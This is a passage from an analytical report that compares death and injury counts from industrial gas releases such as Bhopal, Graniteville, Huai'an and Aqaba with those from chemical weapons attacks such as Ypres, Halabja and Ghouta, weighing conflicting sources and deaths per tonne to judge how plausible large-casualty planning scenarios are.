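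About 98% of the people the ICMR later surveyed had been asleep indoors. Between 60% and 82% of them, depending on the area, ran from their homes when their eyes and throats began to burn, most on foot. Some ran into denser gas. Those who shut their doors and windows, or covered their faces with wet cloth, had much milder symptoms. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of sheltering somewhat, because people could stay indoors more easily where the gas was thin. Housing also limited how much sheltering could help. More than 70% of the people in the worst-hit area lived in *kacha* houses, which are built of makeshift materials and would have let in gas faster than a well-sealed building.

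Hospitals heard first that the gas was ammonia, then phosgene, and only later that it was methyl isocyanate, which their staff did not know how to treat. Dwivedi and colleagues say the company supplied no information on the gas's toxicity or on any antidote, before or after the disaster. Doctors washed patients' eyes and gave oxygen. The city had about 2,000 available beds, and improvised camps took the patients who did not fit. There was also a long argument about cyanide. ICMR researchers found it in the bodies of the dead and reported that patients' symptoms improved in a double-blind trial of sodium thiosulphate, a cyanide antidote. Laboratory work by other Indian government scientists and by Union Carbide did not show that the tank had produced hydrogen cyanide.

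Nobody has estimated how many lives better advice would have saved. The ICMR report says only that wet cloths and staying indoors could have prevented or reduced the severe injuries. Many people died at home or in the street before a doctor could see them, so a warning would probably have saved more lives than better medical guidance.

### Deaths in the first days

Published death tolls for Bhopal range from 829 to 30,000. The government of India counted the dead for its lawsuit against Union Carbide, and the Supreme Court of India (2023) repeated that figure. The government later counted them again for compensation, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court’s Curative Order* reports. Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004) and a survivors' campaign's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* give higher figures.

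| Deaths | Period | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 3–6 December 1984 | ICMR, from municipal and burial-ground records for the affected wards |
| 2,259 | First days | Early official count |
| 2,000–2,500 | First days | Estimate that the ICMR report calls commonly accepted |
| 2,660 | Up to 1988 | Government of India, in its lawsuit |
| 3,787 | Not stated | State government |
| 5,295 | Includes later deaths | Government of India, from compensation cases |
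| More than 7,000 | First days | Amnesty International, 2004 |
| Up to 10,000 | First three days | Amnesty International, 2014 |
| 25,000–30,000 | "Immediate aftermath" | Witnesses, as the survivors' campaign reports them |

The count of 829 deaths is certainly too low. Dwivedi and colleagues explain that thousands of people fled and may have died elsewhere, and that rail passengers, visitors and day labourers had no local address. Some families died with nobody left to report their deaths, and there were rumours that people disposed of bodies without registering the deaths. The researchers therefore prefer an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500, but they don't derive that range from anything.

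The compensation figure has a different bias. The campaign says families filed some 15,000 death claims and the government accepted just over 5,000. A claim needed a surviving relative and acceptable proof, which excluded some genuine deaths, but the prospect of money may have drawn some false claims. In 2010 the government asked the Supreme Court to increase the 1989 settlement, arguing that the settlement had assumed only 3,000 deaths when the true figure was 5,295. The court refused the request in 2023.

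If 10,000 people died in three days, the burial records left out about eleven of every twelve deaths. That is possible in a city where the authorities had lost control, though it is a large omission. A toll of 25,000 would mean the records left out 29 of every 30 deaths, and the campaign itself describes that number as anecdotal. The evidence best fits a toll of between 2,500 and 7,000 in the first days, but does not rule out 10,000.

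The incomplete records are still useful for showing where people died. The ICMR sorted the 36 affected wards by their death rates in those four days:

| Area | Estimated population | Recorded deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely affected | 32,476 | 714 | 22 |
| Moderately affected | 71,917 | 96 | 1.3 |
| Mildly affected | 416,869 | 19 | Under 0.5 |

Two wards with 4% of the city's people had 86% of the recorded deaths. More than half a million people lived in the affected wards, but most lived where the gas caused symptoms but very rarely killed. The ICMR used the death rates to define the areas, so the pattern is partly circular. The concentration of deaths in two wards is still real unless the records missed far more deaths elsewhere.

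### Deaths in later years

Amnesty's 2004 report adds 15,000 deaths in the two decades after the first few days, for a total of about 22,000. *Delayed Mortality Related to the Bhopal Gas Disaster, 1984-1994* (Van Meter, 2016), a master's thesis at Emory University, reports that an Indian minister later adopted a similar total of 22,917 after five survivors went on hunger strike. The government still used 5,295 in its Supreme Court case. The lower official count has since risen only slightly, to "at least 5,479" in The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026).

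Later deaths are hard to count because people also die of ordinary causes. Researchers have to estimate how many more people died than would have without the gas, which requires a comparison group. The ICMR registered 80,021 people from the affected areas in 1985 and 15,931 from parts of Bhopal where nobody had reported symptoms. Fieldworkers then visited their homes, at first every fortnight and later every six months, and recorded deaths and illnesses until 1994.

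Van Meter reanalysed this cohort and estimated about 727 excess deaths between 4 December 1984 and the end of 1986, just over 400 of them in the first four weeks. Van Meter found no significant excess after 1986. The estimate leaves out 3 December, when most of the victims probably died, because the cohort has no data for that day.

It also leaves out any excess deaths in the mildly affected area, which Van Meter merged with the comparison group because the two had similar death rates at the start. If the gas caused one extra death a year for every 1,000 people there (a rate invented for illustration), it would have killed more than 4,000 people in a decade, yet a survey of 18,675 people from that area could easily miss so small a difference.

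A longer study, *Survival Analysis for Cohort of Bhopal Gas Disaster Victims during 1985-2015* (Singh and colleagues, 2023), points to a larger number. It analysed 92,320 members of the ICMR groups over thirty years. Down To Earth's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy at 40* (2024) reports that 5,540 of the exposed members died and that their risk of death was 1.3 times that of the unexposed. The difference in risk had almost disappeared by the last few years of the study.

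If the risk of death was 1.3 times as high, the gas accounted for about 1,280 of those 5,540 deaths. Scaling that up to everyone in the affected wards gives roughly 8,000. This estimate is crude, because the cohort heavily over-represented the worst-hit neighbourhoods, which inflates it, and fieldworkers lost track of people who moved away and later died, which lowers it. Van Meter also notes that the ICMR collected no data in 1994 and 1995 and then handed the work to other agencies, which used slightly different methods. The cohort data are consistent with anything from under a thousand later deaths to several thousand. Amnesty's figure of 15,000 is higher than the published results suggest, though the data are too weak to exclude it.

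Bhopal's death toll from the first days is the better one to compare with the tolls of chemical weapons attacks, because those rarely include deaths years later.

### The injured, and those exposed before birth

Official records list 568,292 people injured, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* (2023). That is more than the ICMR's estimate of the population of the affected wards in 1984, so the official count amounts to nearly everyone living in the area, plus visitors and others. Over 95% of the people surveyed there reported trouble with their lungs or eyes that night, which makes so high a count more believable, but the injuries ranged from a few days of sore eyes to permanent lung damage.

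Counts of serious injuries vary widely by source. In 1988 the government told the courts that 30,000 to 40,000 people had serious injuries. A 2006 affidavit listed about 3,900 people with severe and permanent disabilities, but the minister who raised the death toll to 22,917 put the number permanently disabled at 508,432, about 130 times as many.

Many survivors stayed ill. Between January and October 1989, twelve clinics and hospitals in Bhopal saw an average of 3,719 gas-affected outpatients a day. In the worst-hit area, fieldworkers found 12% of men and 17% of women ill a year after the leak. In 1994, rates in the affected areas were still higher than in the comparison group. The survey takers suspected that some people exaggerated their symptoms while the government was deciding on compensation. Kumari (2026), in the Hindi newspaper *Nai Dunia*, reports that about 150,000 of some 570,000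 victims are still active patients at the hospital set up for them, though after 42 years much of that illness must have other causes.

The evidence of harm to pregnancies is strong for the weeks after the leak. In the worst-hit area, 523 of every 1,000 pregnancies recorded for December 1984 ended in miscarriage, compared with 83 in the comparison area. A separate ICMR study of 2,566 women who were pregnant that night recorded 373 miscarriages and 82 stillbirths but found no increase in birth defects. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that stillbirths tripled and newborn deaths doubled.

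Claims about people who were exposed in the womb and survived are less certain. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) used national surveys of 40,786 women and 7,031 men in the state of Madhya Pradesh in 2015–16, and of 13,369 people in 1999. It compared people born near Bhopal in 1985 with those born in other years or further away, to cancel out lasting differences between places or generations. Men exposed in the womb had about 27 times the risk of cancer and two fewer years of schooling, according to BMJ Group, which published the study. Fewer boys than usual were born in the area in 1985. McCord told Michigan Public (2023) that male fetuses are generally more likely to die after a shock to a pregnant woman's health.

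The cancer result needs particular caution. The 2015–16 survey included men aged 15 to 49, about 200 for each year of birth across the whole state, and only some of them lived near Bhopal. A few cancers could therefore produce a 27-fold difference. The study also counted people up to 100 kilometres away as exposed, while the ICMR found wards within the city where nobody had symptoms. The cancer finding fits what else is known about the gas less well than the finding about boys, which is more consistent with the record of miscarriages.

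### Union Carbide's claim of sabotage

Union Carbide maintains that a worker deliberately let water into the tank. Ashok Kalelkar made the company's fullest case for this in a paper he presented at a chemical engineering conference in London in 1988. He worked for Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that Union Carbide had hired. Kalelkar concluded that a disgruntled employee had wanted to spoil the tank's contents, but did not suggest that the employee meant to release gas over the city.

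The evidence was circumstantial. A supervisor reported signs of tampering at the tank the next morning. Kalelkar thought staff had altered the plant's logs to hide what they knew, and found that witnesses contradicted one another about the hours before the leak. He also argued that the main rival explanation, in which water came from a crew cleaning pipes elsewhere in the unit, was physically impossible.

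Indian government scientists who investigated in 1985 had favoured the pipe-cleaning explanation. T. R. Chouhan, a former operator at the plant, and other critics rejected the sabotage theory and accused the company of using it to escape liability. Much of the testimony was given a year or more after the leak, partly because the Indian authorities had at first kept the company away from the workers. Nobody has been charged with sabotage. Union Carbide settled the civil case for $470 million in 1989, so its evidence was never tested at trial. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former employees of the subsidiary, including its chairman, of causing death by negligence.

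Dwivedi and colleagues blame the state of the plant. They list three earlier gas leaks there, in 1982 and 1983, and note that on the night of the disaster the refrigeration unit was gone and the equipment meant to neutralise escaping gas did not work. In their view, the disaster would not have happened if the company had maintained its safety devices.

This answers a different question from Kalelkar's. A plant can be both negligently run and sabotaged, and the broken equipment would have failed to stop the gas however the water got in. The sabotage theory remains unproven because it depends on evidence from an interested party, but no independent body has ever ruled on the technical dispute about the pipes.

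If Kalelkar was right, sabotage of a chemical plant has killed thousands of people once, and the saboteur apparently intended to ruin a batch of pesticide ingredient. If the Indian investigators were right, Bhopal shows what an accident can do, and using it as a precedent for sabotage also assumes that a saboteur could cause a release as bad.

### How far Bhopal works as a precedent

Bhopal shows that an industrial gas release can kill people on the same scale as a major chemical weapons attack. The release killed at least 2,000 people and probably more, compared with the 3,200 to 5,000 deaths usually given for Halabja, the Iraqi town that government forces attacked with chemical weapons in 1988. At Bhopal, roughly 40 tons of gas escaped near homes close to the plant's fence. That amount is well within what industry stores elsewhere, and homes that close to plants are common in many countries.

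The chemical was more unusual. Far more sites hold chlorine or ammonia, and the same tonnage of either would endanger a smaller area.

Distance mattered as much as toxicity. The ICMR report concludes that nobody would have been hurt if there had been no homes within 4 kilometres of the factory. That is probably too strong, since some people further away had symptoms, but it fits the concentration of deaths in two wards. At the recorded death rate in those wards, a release of the same intensity would have to cover nearly 800,000 people to kill the 17,500 in the American chlorine planning scenario. Even if the true rate was ten times the recorded one, it would have to cover about 80,000, more than twice the population of the two wards. The planners assumed a release considerably worse than Bhopal, with a less toxic gas. Robert Stephan's figure of "under 10,000" for the worst American facility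 is easier to reconcile with Bhopal.

The lack of emergency planning was the easiest part of the disaster to correct, and American laws passed after Bhopal require facilities to plan for a release. The 2016 chlorine release in West Virginia was roughly twice the weight of Bhopal's, but planning alone doesn't explain the better outcome, because far fewer people lived nearby and the gas was less toxic. Emergency plans also depend on someone raising the alarm in time, and at Bhopal the people who could have done so switched the siren off.

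## What chlorine accidents show, from Graniteville to Aqaba

Chlorine accidents are a better guide than Bhopal to what a typical industrial release would do, because chlorine is present at far more sites and on far more trains than methyl isocyanate. One unusually closely studied accident happened on 6 January 2005, when a rail car broke open in Graniteville, South Carolina, a mill town of 7,000 people. David Van Sickle, who led the main hospital study, called it one of the largest community exposures to chlorine since the First World War, according to HealthDay News' *Preparing for a Chlorine Gas Disaster*.

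The collision happened because a crew finished work on a side track and failed to reset the switch for the main line, according to *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*, a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. At 2:39 in the morning, the next train ran onto the side track at 47 miles an hour and hit a parked train. Sixteen of its 42 freight cars derailed, including three tank cars that each held about 90 tons of chlorine. One of the three tank cars ruptured.

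Buckley, Hunter and colleagues (2011), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Chlorine Transport and Fate*, reconstructed how the gas spread. Chlorine is heavier than air, so the cloud first sank into the shallow valley of a creek to the west. Over the next three hours it mixed with the air, and a light wind carried it north. In its path were the grounds of a large textile mill, where about 180 people were working the night shift.

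Nine people died, eight of them at work. Six worked at the mill, one was a truck driver at a mill building and one was the engineer of the moving train. The ninth was in a house nearby. Roughly one in 30 of the mill's night shift died, compared with one person at home, although some 5,400 people lived within a mile of the crash.

Jeff Wilkinson, who reconstructed the night for *The State* in May 2005, found that eight of the nine people killed had died before rescuers could assemble, most of them within minutes. People who fled uphill lived, while some who ran down towards the creek died. Of those who stayed inside the mill, three died and others survived for hours until help came.

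Official warnings could not have saved them. The state's emergency agency advised people to leave at 5:09 a.m. The county's automated telephone system told residents to stay indoors at 6:27 a.m. and to leave at 4 p.m., according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). By then the evacuation was mainly a precaution in case the other two tank cars leaked while crews emptied them. The number of evacuees, 5,400, is therefore a poor measure of how many people the gas harmed.

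### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of the chlorine released run from 42 to 90 tons. Some of the difference comes from units. American sources usually mean short tons of 907 kilograms, so the 60 tons that Buckley and colleagues take from NTSB equal the 54 metric tons in *Respiratory symptoms and lung function 8–10 months after community exposure* (Clark, Chanda and colleagues, 2013). CDC's *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*, published three weeks after the crash, gives 11,500 gallons of "chlorine gas", but that much gas would weigh only about 130 kilograms. The figure must refer to the liquid chlorine the car carried, which would weigh a little over 60 metric tons.

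Other differences between the estimates are real, though 60 tons is the best-supported figure. Van Sickle, Wenck and colleagues, in *Acute health effects after exposure to chlorine gas*, give a range of 42 to 60 tons. *Modeling Dispersion from Toxic Gas Released after a Train Collision in Graniteville* gives 70 tons. The highest figure comes from ASPR TRACIE's *The Effect of Chemical Incidents on Hospitals* (2019), a US government health preparedness service's interview with a doctor who treated the victims, which gives a range of 46 to 90 tons. Ninety tons was the car's entire load, and that is too high because the NTSB reports that crews removed leftover chlorine after the accident. Some estimates may also cover only the first rush of gas, since the car leaked for four days before workers patched it.

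The number of patients also depends on who counted them and when. CDC's early count was at least 529 people seeking care and 69 admitted to hospital. NTSB reported 554 and 75. Van Sickle and colleagues, who had more time and included private clinics, found 597 and 71. *Temporal Trends in Cardiovascular Hospital Discharges Following a Mass Chlorine Exposure Event* reports more than 840 emergency and outpatient visits, but one person can make several. Clark and colleagues refer to 1,384 "known casualties", which appears to include people who joined a health registry in the months after the accident. Nobody has counted everyone who breathed the gas.

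All the sources agree that nine people died at Graniteville. That is about one in 67 of those who died or sought care, and one death for every eight patients admitted to hospital. The government's chlorine planning scenario has nearly the same ratio of deaths to hospitalisations, about one to six, so its assumption about how severely chlorine hurts people was reasonable. However, the scenario describes a much larger event, with almost 2,000 times as many deaths.

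### Who became seriously ill

Health officials began investigating at once. Mary Anne Wenck and colleagues, in *Rapid assessment of exposure to chlorine released from a train derailment* (2007), rated each patient's exposure using the patient's distance from the release, the length of exposure and the patient's own description of it. They counted death or a hospital stay of at least three nights as a severe outcome. Patients with moderate to extreme exposure were 15.2 times as likely to have a severe outcome as those with lower ratings.

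Nobody had measured the chlorine in the air, so the ratings relied partly on memory. People who became very ill may have remembered their exposure as worse than it was, which would inflate the ratio. Buckley and colleagues found that their computer model of the cloud agreed well with the ratings, but they chose one of the model's settings partly because it gave the best match. Even if the ratio of 15.2 is too high, the pattern fits the deaths, which were nearly all among people close to the crash.

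Van Sickle and colleagues then reviewed the medical records of all 71 people admitted to nine hospitals in South Carolina and Georgia, along with the autopsies. Of these patients, 87% were men and 62% were mill workers. Twenty-five needed intensive care. Forty-one had blood oxygen low enough to meet the criteria for acute lung injury or its more severe form, acute respiratory distress syndrome. Neither age nor smoking nor existing illness clearly predicted how long a patient stayed in the hospital.

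Only one of the 71 inpatients died. The rest went home after a median of four days, though one stayed for 29. Patients who reached a hospital alive therefore had a very good chance of surviving, even with badly injured lungs. This may not hold in a much larger release. Seven patients needed a ventilator, and Van Sickle and colleagues warn that a large event could require a great many. *The Immediate Pulmonary Disease Pattern following Exposure to High Concentrations* gives 23 ventilated patients among the same 71. The figure of seven comes from the fuller review of records, and 23 is suspiciously close to the number in intensive care. The difference matters for planning because, if 23 is right, a third of inpatients needed a ventilator rather than a tenth.

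### Lung damage months later

Clark and colleagues reported on 259 volunteers who were screened eight to ten months after the accident. All had been within a mile of the derailment. Of the 220 who completed usable breathing tests, 147 (67%) had an abnormal result. Half had a new cough, wheeze, breathlessness or tight chest that had persisted since the accident, but 65 people with abnormal tests reported no such symptoms.

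By the team's definition, a healthy person has a 5% chance of an abnormal result on each of three measures, so at most 15% of healthy people would have at least one, far below the 67% found in the screening. However, the volunteers came from a registry that people joined by calling a hotline, often because they were worried about their health. Forty-seven of them already had chronic lung disease, and nobody tested a comparison group from elsewhere. The screening shows that many people in Graniteville had poor lung function, but not how much of this the chlorine caused.

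*Lung Function before and after a Large Chlorine Gas Release in Graniteville* (2016) had a stronger design because it used breathing tests of the mill's workers from before the accident. Doctors express FEV1, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value predicted for someone of that age, sex and height. The workers' average fell by 4.2 percentage points in the year of the accident. Forced vital capacity, all the air a person can force out in one full breath, partly recovered in the second year. But the share of workers whose FEV1 was falling unusually fast rose over the 18 months after the release.

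An average fall of about four points is modest, though the workers who breathed the most gas probably lost much more. It is too small to turn a mostly healthy population into one where two-thirds have abnormal lungs, so much of the 67% probably reflects who volunteered and the condition of their lungs before the accident. Chlorine did cause lasting injury at Graniteville, but the number of people affected is uncertain.

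### A 14-bed emergency department

The nearest large hospital had 14 emergency beds, one overnight doctor and one free intensive care bed. Stephen Grant, an emergency doctor called in that night, described the response in the ASPR TRACIE interview. The first call from county dispatchers came about 15 minutes after the crash. Patients began arriving within minutes, and many had made their own way there.

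Wenck and colleagues found that at least 95 patients travelled in private vehicles, so nobody had sorted them by severity or washed off the chemical before they arrived. The hospital had no decontamination area because of building work. Staff first heard that the chemical was sodium nitrate, then methanol, although people at the scene already knew it was chlorine. Grant said the mistake wasted a lot of time. The hospital also treated some people without registering them, which is another reason the counts differ.

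The hospital staff cancelled operations, which freed 20 beds, and used the surgical recovery room as a second intensive care unit. Paediatricians looked after people with milder symptoms. School buses took some patients to hospitals further away. By four in the afternoon the hospital had admitted 24 people, and it never ran out of ventilators.

The emergency department was strained for days, seeing 90 chlorine patients on the first day and 292 over the week. Some of the later patients had seemed well at first, before their lungs began to fill with fluid. But nearly all the serious cases arrived early, and 63 of the 71 admissions across all nine hospitals were on the day of the accident.

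### Other large releases

CDC describes two earlier American accidents, including one at Festus, Missouri, in August 2002, when a hose burst while workers were unloading a rail car. Sixty-seven people were hurt, 61 of them members of the public, but hospitals admitted only two and nobody died. CDC puts the release at 16,900 pounds, but the federal Chemical Safety Board later put it at 48,000.

At Macdona, Texas, in June 2004, one train hit another and punctured a car, releasing about 90,000 pounds of chlorine. At least two-thirds of it reacted with sodium hydroxide to form a bleach solution, so no more than a third drifted away as gas. Three people died. CDC attributed two of the deaths to chlorine and the train conductor's to the impact, but federal accident investigators later concluded that the gas had killed all three.

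CDC's wider data show how unusual these events were. Sixteen states recorded 1,165 releases of hazardous substances from railways between 1999 and 2004. Four people died in these releases, three of them at Macdona. Chlorine accounted for only 11 of the substances released. The figures exclude Graniteville because South Carolina was not one of the 16 states.

Less than three months after Graniteville, a smaller chlorine release in Huai'an, eastern China, killed about three times as many people. On 29 March 2005 an overloaded tanker truck crashed on an expressway and leaked roughly 30 to 40 tonnes of chlorine. Chinese authorities reported 29 deaths, and several hundred people went to hospital. Most of the dead were villagers who lived beside the road.

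In June 2022 a crane at the Jordanian port of Aqaba dropped a tank of about 25 tonnes of chlorine onto a ship's deck. Officials reported 13 deaths and more than 250 people injured. The pattern was closer to Graniteville's, because the dead were port workers and ship's crew near the tank, not residents of the city some distance away.

In August 2025, chlorine leaked from a water treatment station in Iraq, on a road between Najaf and Karbala that was crowded with pilgrims. Health officials said 621 people needed treatment for breathing trouble but reported no deaths. By most counts, more people were treated after this leak than after Graniteville.

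The table sets these accidents beside the West Virginia rail car of 2016.

| Release | Chlorine, tonnes | Deaths | People treated | Deaths per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festus, 2002 | 8–22 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Macdona, 2004 | 41 | 2–3 | About 40 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Graniteville, 2005 | 38–59 | 9 | 529–597 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Huai'an, 2005 | 30–40 | 29 | Several hundred | 0.7–1.0 |
| West Virginia, 2016 | 82 | 0 | A few | 0 |
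| Aqaba, 2022 | About 25 | 13 | More than 250 | 0.5 |
| Najaf–Karbala road, 2025 | Unknown | 0 | 621 | 0 |

### Deaths per tonne

Safety engineers sometimes divide the deaths in an accident by the tonnes released to get a mortality index, which allows a rough comparison between chemicals and between accidents of different sizes. The six accidents in the table with a known tonnage released about 250 tonnes in total and killed about 54 people, or roughly one person for every five tonnes.

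The release of about 40 tons of gas at Bhopal killed at least 2,000 people, which is more than 50 deaths per tonne and some 250 times the chlorine average. Differences in housing and warning account for some of that gap, but the gas was also much more poisonous than chlorine. Applying Bhopal's ratio to a chlorine tank would greatly overestimate the deaths.

The highest American estimates are also far above the tolls the index implies. At the average rate, a full 90-ton rail car would kill about 16 people, and at Huai'an's rate it would kill between 60 and 80. The 100,000 deaths once predicted for a single chlorine car in Washington would require more than 1,200 deaths per tonne, over 5,000 times the average. At the average rate, it would take about 80,000 tonnes, or nearly a thousand full rail cars, to cause the 17,500 deaths in the chlorine planning scenario.

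These comparisons can help check whether an estimate is plausible, but the index varies too much to make predictions. The largest release in the table killed nobody, and Huai'an's figure is at least ten times Macdona's. The number of people close to the tank matters more than the tonnage, and none of these accidents happened in the centre of a large city or beside a dense crowd. Doubling the amount of gas also does not necessarily double the deaths.

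The choice of accidents also affects the comparison, because people remember and write about the releases that hurt somebody. Of the 11 chlorine releases in CDC's rail data, the nine other than Festus and Macdona killed at most one person in total. Most were probably small, so including them would hardly change the deaths per tonne but would greatly lower the average number of deaths per accident.

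### Would another hour or another wind have killed hundreds?

Many accounts of Graniteville describe the town as lucky. *The Graniteville Chlorine Disaster*, from CTIF, the international association of fire and rescue services, states that at another time of day or in different wind "the casualties could have been counted in the hundreds", and perhaps thousands. Casualties were already in the hundreds if the injured are included, so the claim is striking only if it means deaths, and CTIF gives no calculation for it.

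Wilkinson's article has the most specific evidence. During the day shift, about 40 more workers would have been in the mill buildings nearest the crash. A middle school two blocks away was empty at that hour but would have had about 500 children in it during classes. The air was nearly still, so the gas settled in the least populated part of town instead of rolling through the houses on the ridge. Two more chlorine cars had derailed without breaking open. Emergency workers initially ordered hundreds of body bags, and local officials had good reason to feel they had escaped something worse.

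Six of the 180 mill workers died, or 3.3%. As a rough estimate, the same death rate would have killed one or two of the additional day workers and about 17 of 500 schoolchildren. The total would have been about 27, close to the toll at Huai'an. For 200 people to die, the chlorine would have had to kill more than a quarter of all the workers and children, about eight times the death rate in the mill.

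That estimate could be too low. The school might have received more gas than the mill did on average, and some children would have been outdoors. It could also be too high, because people who are awake in daylight can see a green cloud and escape sooner, and teachers or managers can help them.

The effect of the wind is harder to assess. Another direction would have carried the gas over more homes, but only one of the thousands of residents within a mile died at home, and ten such deaths would have raised the total to only 18. If the gas had killed 3.3% of everyone within a mile, about 180 people would have died, but that would have required conditions as bad as those in the mill across the whole circle at once. A real cloud covers only part of the circle, and the severe bleaching of plants, which marks where the gas was thick, extended only about a kilometre.

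So dozens of deaths were quite possible at Graniteville, and the low hundreds cannot be ruled out if several things had gone wrong together. Thousands of deaths from the one car would have been a large part of the town's population, and nothing in the record of chlorine accidents supports that. The highest toll usually cited for a chlorine accident is about 60, at Zărnești in Romania in 1939. Wilkinson also reports that experts said all three cars together could have killed everyone in Graniteville, but the article gives no basis for this, and three times the actual toll would be 27.

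Computer models can produce much higher casualty estimates, but they have a poor record on these accidents. Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019) note that the releases at Festus, Macdona and Graniteville each killed fewer than ten people, while models often predict far more deaths. They ask whether the models are wrong or people run them incorrectly. Either way, a model that overstates the deaths from the actual Graniteville release is weak support for a claim about the hypothetical one.

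## What chemical weapons attacks have done

Most chemical weapons attacks have killed no more people than the chlorine accidents at Graniteville or Huai'an. A few have killed around a thousand or more, and governments carried out all of those. The death tolls are often as uncertain as Bhopal's because the attacks usually happened during wars, when nobody could count the dead properly.

### The First World War

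The usual figures for gas casualties in the First World War come from *Chemicals in War* (1937) by Augustin Prentiss, a US Army chemical officer. It gives about 1.3 million casualties, of whom about 91,000 died. Russia accounts for 56,000 of those deaths, a number historians have especially doubted because Russian wartime records were poor. Without Russia, the total is about 35,000 deaths among 820,000 casualties, and the share who died falls from 7% to a little over 4%.

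Even the full 91,000 deaths, spread over three and a half years of fighting, come to about 70 a day. The armies used well over 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents, so they killed less than one person per tonne. That rate is close to Huai'an's and far below Bhopal's, though for most of the war the armies were attacking soldiers who had gas masks.

The first large attack, the release of about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915, hit soldiers who had no masks. Modern estimates range from about 800 to 1,400 deaths, well below the 5,000 in Allied wartime accounts. The modern estimates imply between five and nine deaths per tonne, more than 20 times the average for the chlorine accidents. Ypres is the best evidence that chlorine can kill about a thousand people in one event, but the victims were front-line troops rather than residents of a town.

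### Halabja, 1988

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard and nerve agents. Most accounts give 3,200 to 5,000 deaths and 7,000 to 10,000 injuries. The lower death toll is the number of names that Shorsh Resool, a Kurdish researcher, collected in interviews with survivors. It is a minimum, since in some families no one survived to name the dead. Kurdish officials and most journalists use the higher death toll, which is a round estimate.

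The Halabja attack is the deadliest chemical attack on civilians on record. According to reported figures, between a quarter and two-fifths of the casualties died. The true share was probably lower, because people with mild symptoms in a war zone often fled without seeing a doctor and so were not counted.

### Why counts for Ghouta run from 281 to 1,729

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit two opposition-held areas in the suburbs of Damascus, 16 kilometres apart. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but gave no death toll. Wikipedia's *Ghouta chemical attack* lists estimates from 281 to 1,729 deaths.

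The two best-known low death tolls for the 2013 Ghouta attack are partial counts. French intelligence officers counted 281 dead in 47 videos. Their report, which Scientific American's *French Report Concludes Syrian Government Used Sarin* reproduces in translation, also includes outside estimates of about 1,500. Doctors Without Borders reported 355 deaths among some 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported, a count that excludes people who died at home or in other hospitals.

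Syrian groups that listed the dead counted more deaths. The Violations Documentation Center listed 923. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 1,119 civilians and 25 fighters killed, and about 5,935 people who had trouble breathing (SNHR, 2025). The US government announced 1,429 deaths within days of the attack but did not explain in detail how it had counted them. The rounder figure of 1,400, which a senior UN official still used in June 2026, probably comes from that announcement.

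The American total also includes more children, at least 426 compared with 99 in the Syrian network's. Even if all 285 extra deaths in the American total were children, they would not account for this difference, so at least one count of children must be wrong or the two must define a child differently.

Videos are not a reliable guide either, because people filming in an emergency don't film a representative sample of casualties. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes a study of YouTube footage in which 97% of 130 casualties were male, but the Syrian network's list of the dead includes 194 women.

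A toll of roughly 900 to 1,400 fits the evidence best. Human Rights Watch, which investigated soon after the attack, wrote only of "hundreds of civilians". That is the safest description for readers who don't want to rely on lists from one side of a civil war.

More evidence may come out now that the Assad government has fallen. Investigators have found a cache of chemical weapons in Syria that includes rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The new authorities say they have arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Investigators could learn a lot from these records about who ordered the attack, but probably less about how many people it killed.

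### Khan Shaykhun, Douma and the smaller Syrian attacks

The sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 killed at least 83 people and injured 293, according to the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria. Some medical and monitoring groups put the deaths nearer 100. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* covers 17 patients admitted to one hospital. All of them had low blood oxygen, but 82% were fully conscious when they arrived. Such studies miss people who died before reaching a doctor, so they understate how deadly an attack was.

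OPCW investigators concluded that chlorine killed 43 people, whom they identified by name, and affected dozens more at Douma on 7 April 2018. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that they attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. Syria and Russia said opposition groups had staged it, and two former OPCW inspectors disputed part of the technical evidence. If the finding is right, as the later and fuller investigation suggests, Douma is the deadliest confirmed chlorine attack of recent decades. Its death toll is slightly higher than Huai'an's and slightly lower than that of the 1939 accident at Zărnești.

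Most of the other attacks the OPCW has investigated in Syria injured tens of people. At Ltamenah in March 2017, chlorine affected at least 30 people and, five days later, sarin affected at least 60, according to Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime* (2020). About a dozen people needed treatment after an attack on Saraqib in 2018, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town*. Arab News reported that investigators blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard attack on Marea in 2015.

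In the latest finding, OPCW (2026) reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people identified by name and affecting dozens more. The report's summary mentions no deaths. The team drew on more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and the report came out over nine years after the attack. Few industrial accidents are investigated this closely, so the injury counts for these attacks are often better documented than those for much larger industrial releases.

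The team chose incidents to investigate partly by their severity, so the typical chlorine attack in Syria was probably even less harmful than these. The low tolls may also reflect what the attackers wanted. SNHR (2026), discussing the Kafr Zeita findings, notes that chlorine had "limited direct military effectiveness" and that government forces used it to intimidate people and impose control. An attacker who wants people to flee doesn't need to kill many of them, so these attacks don't show the most harm chlorine could do.

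### The allegations in Sudan

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expresses great concern about the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use around the world. One of the most prominent allegations involves Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023.

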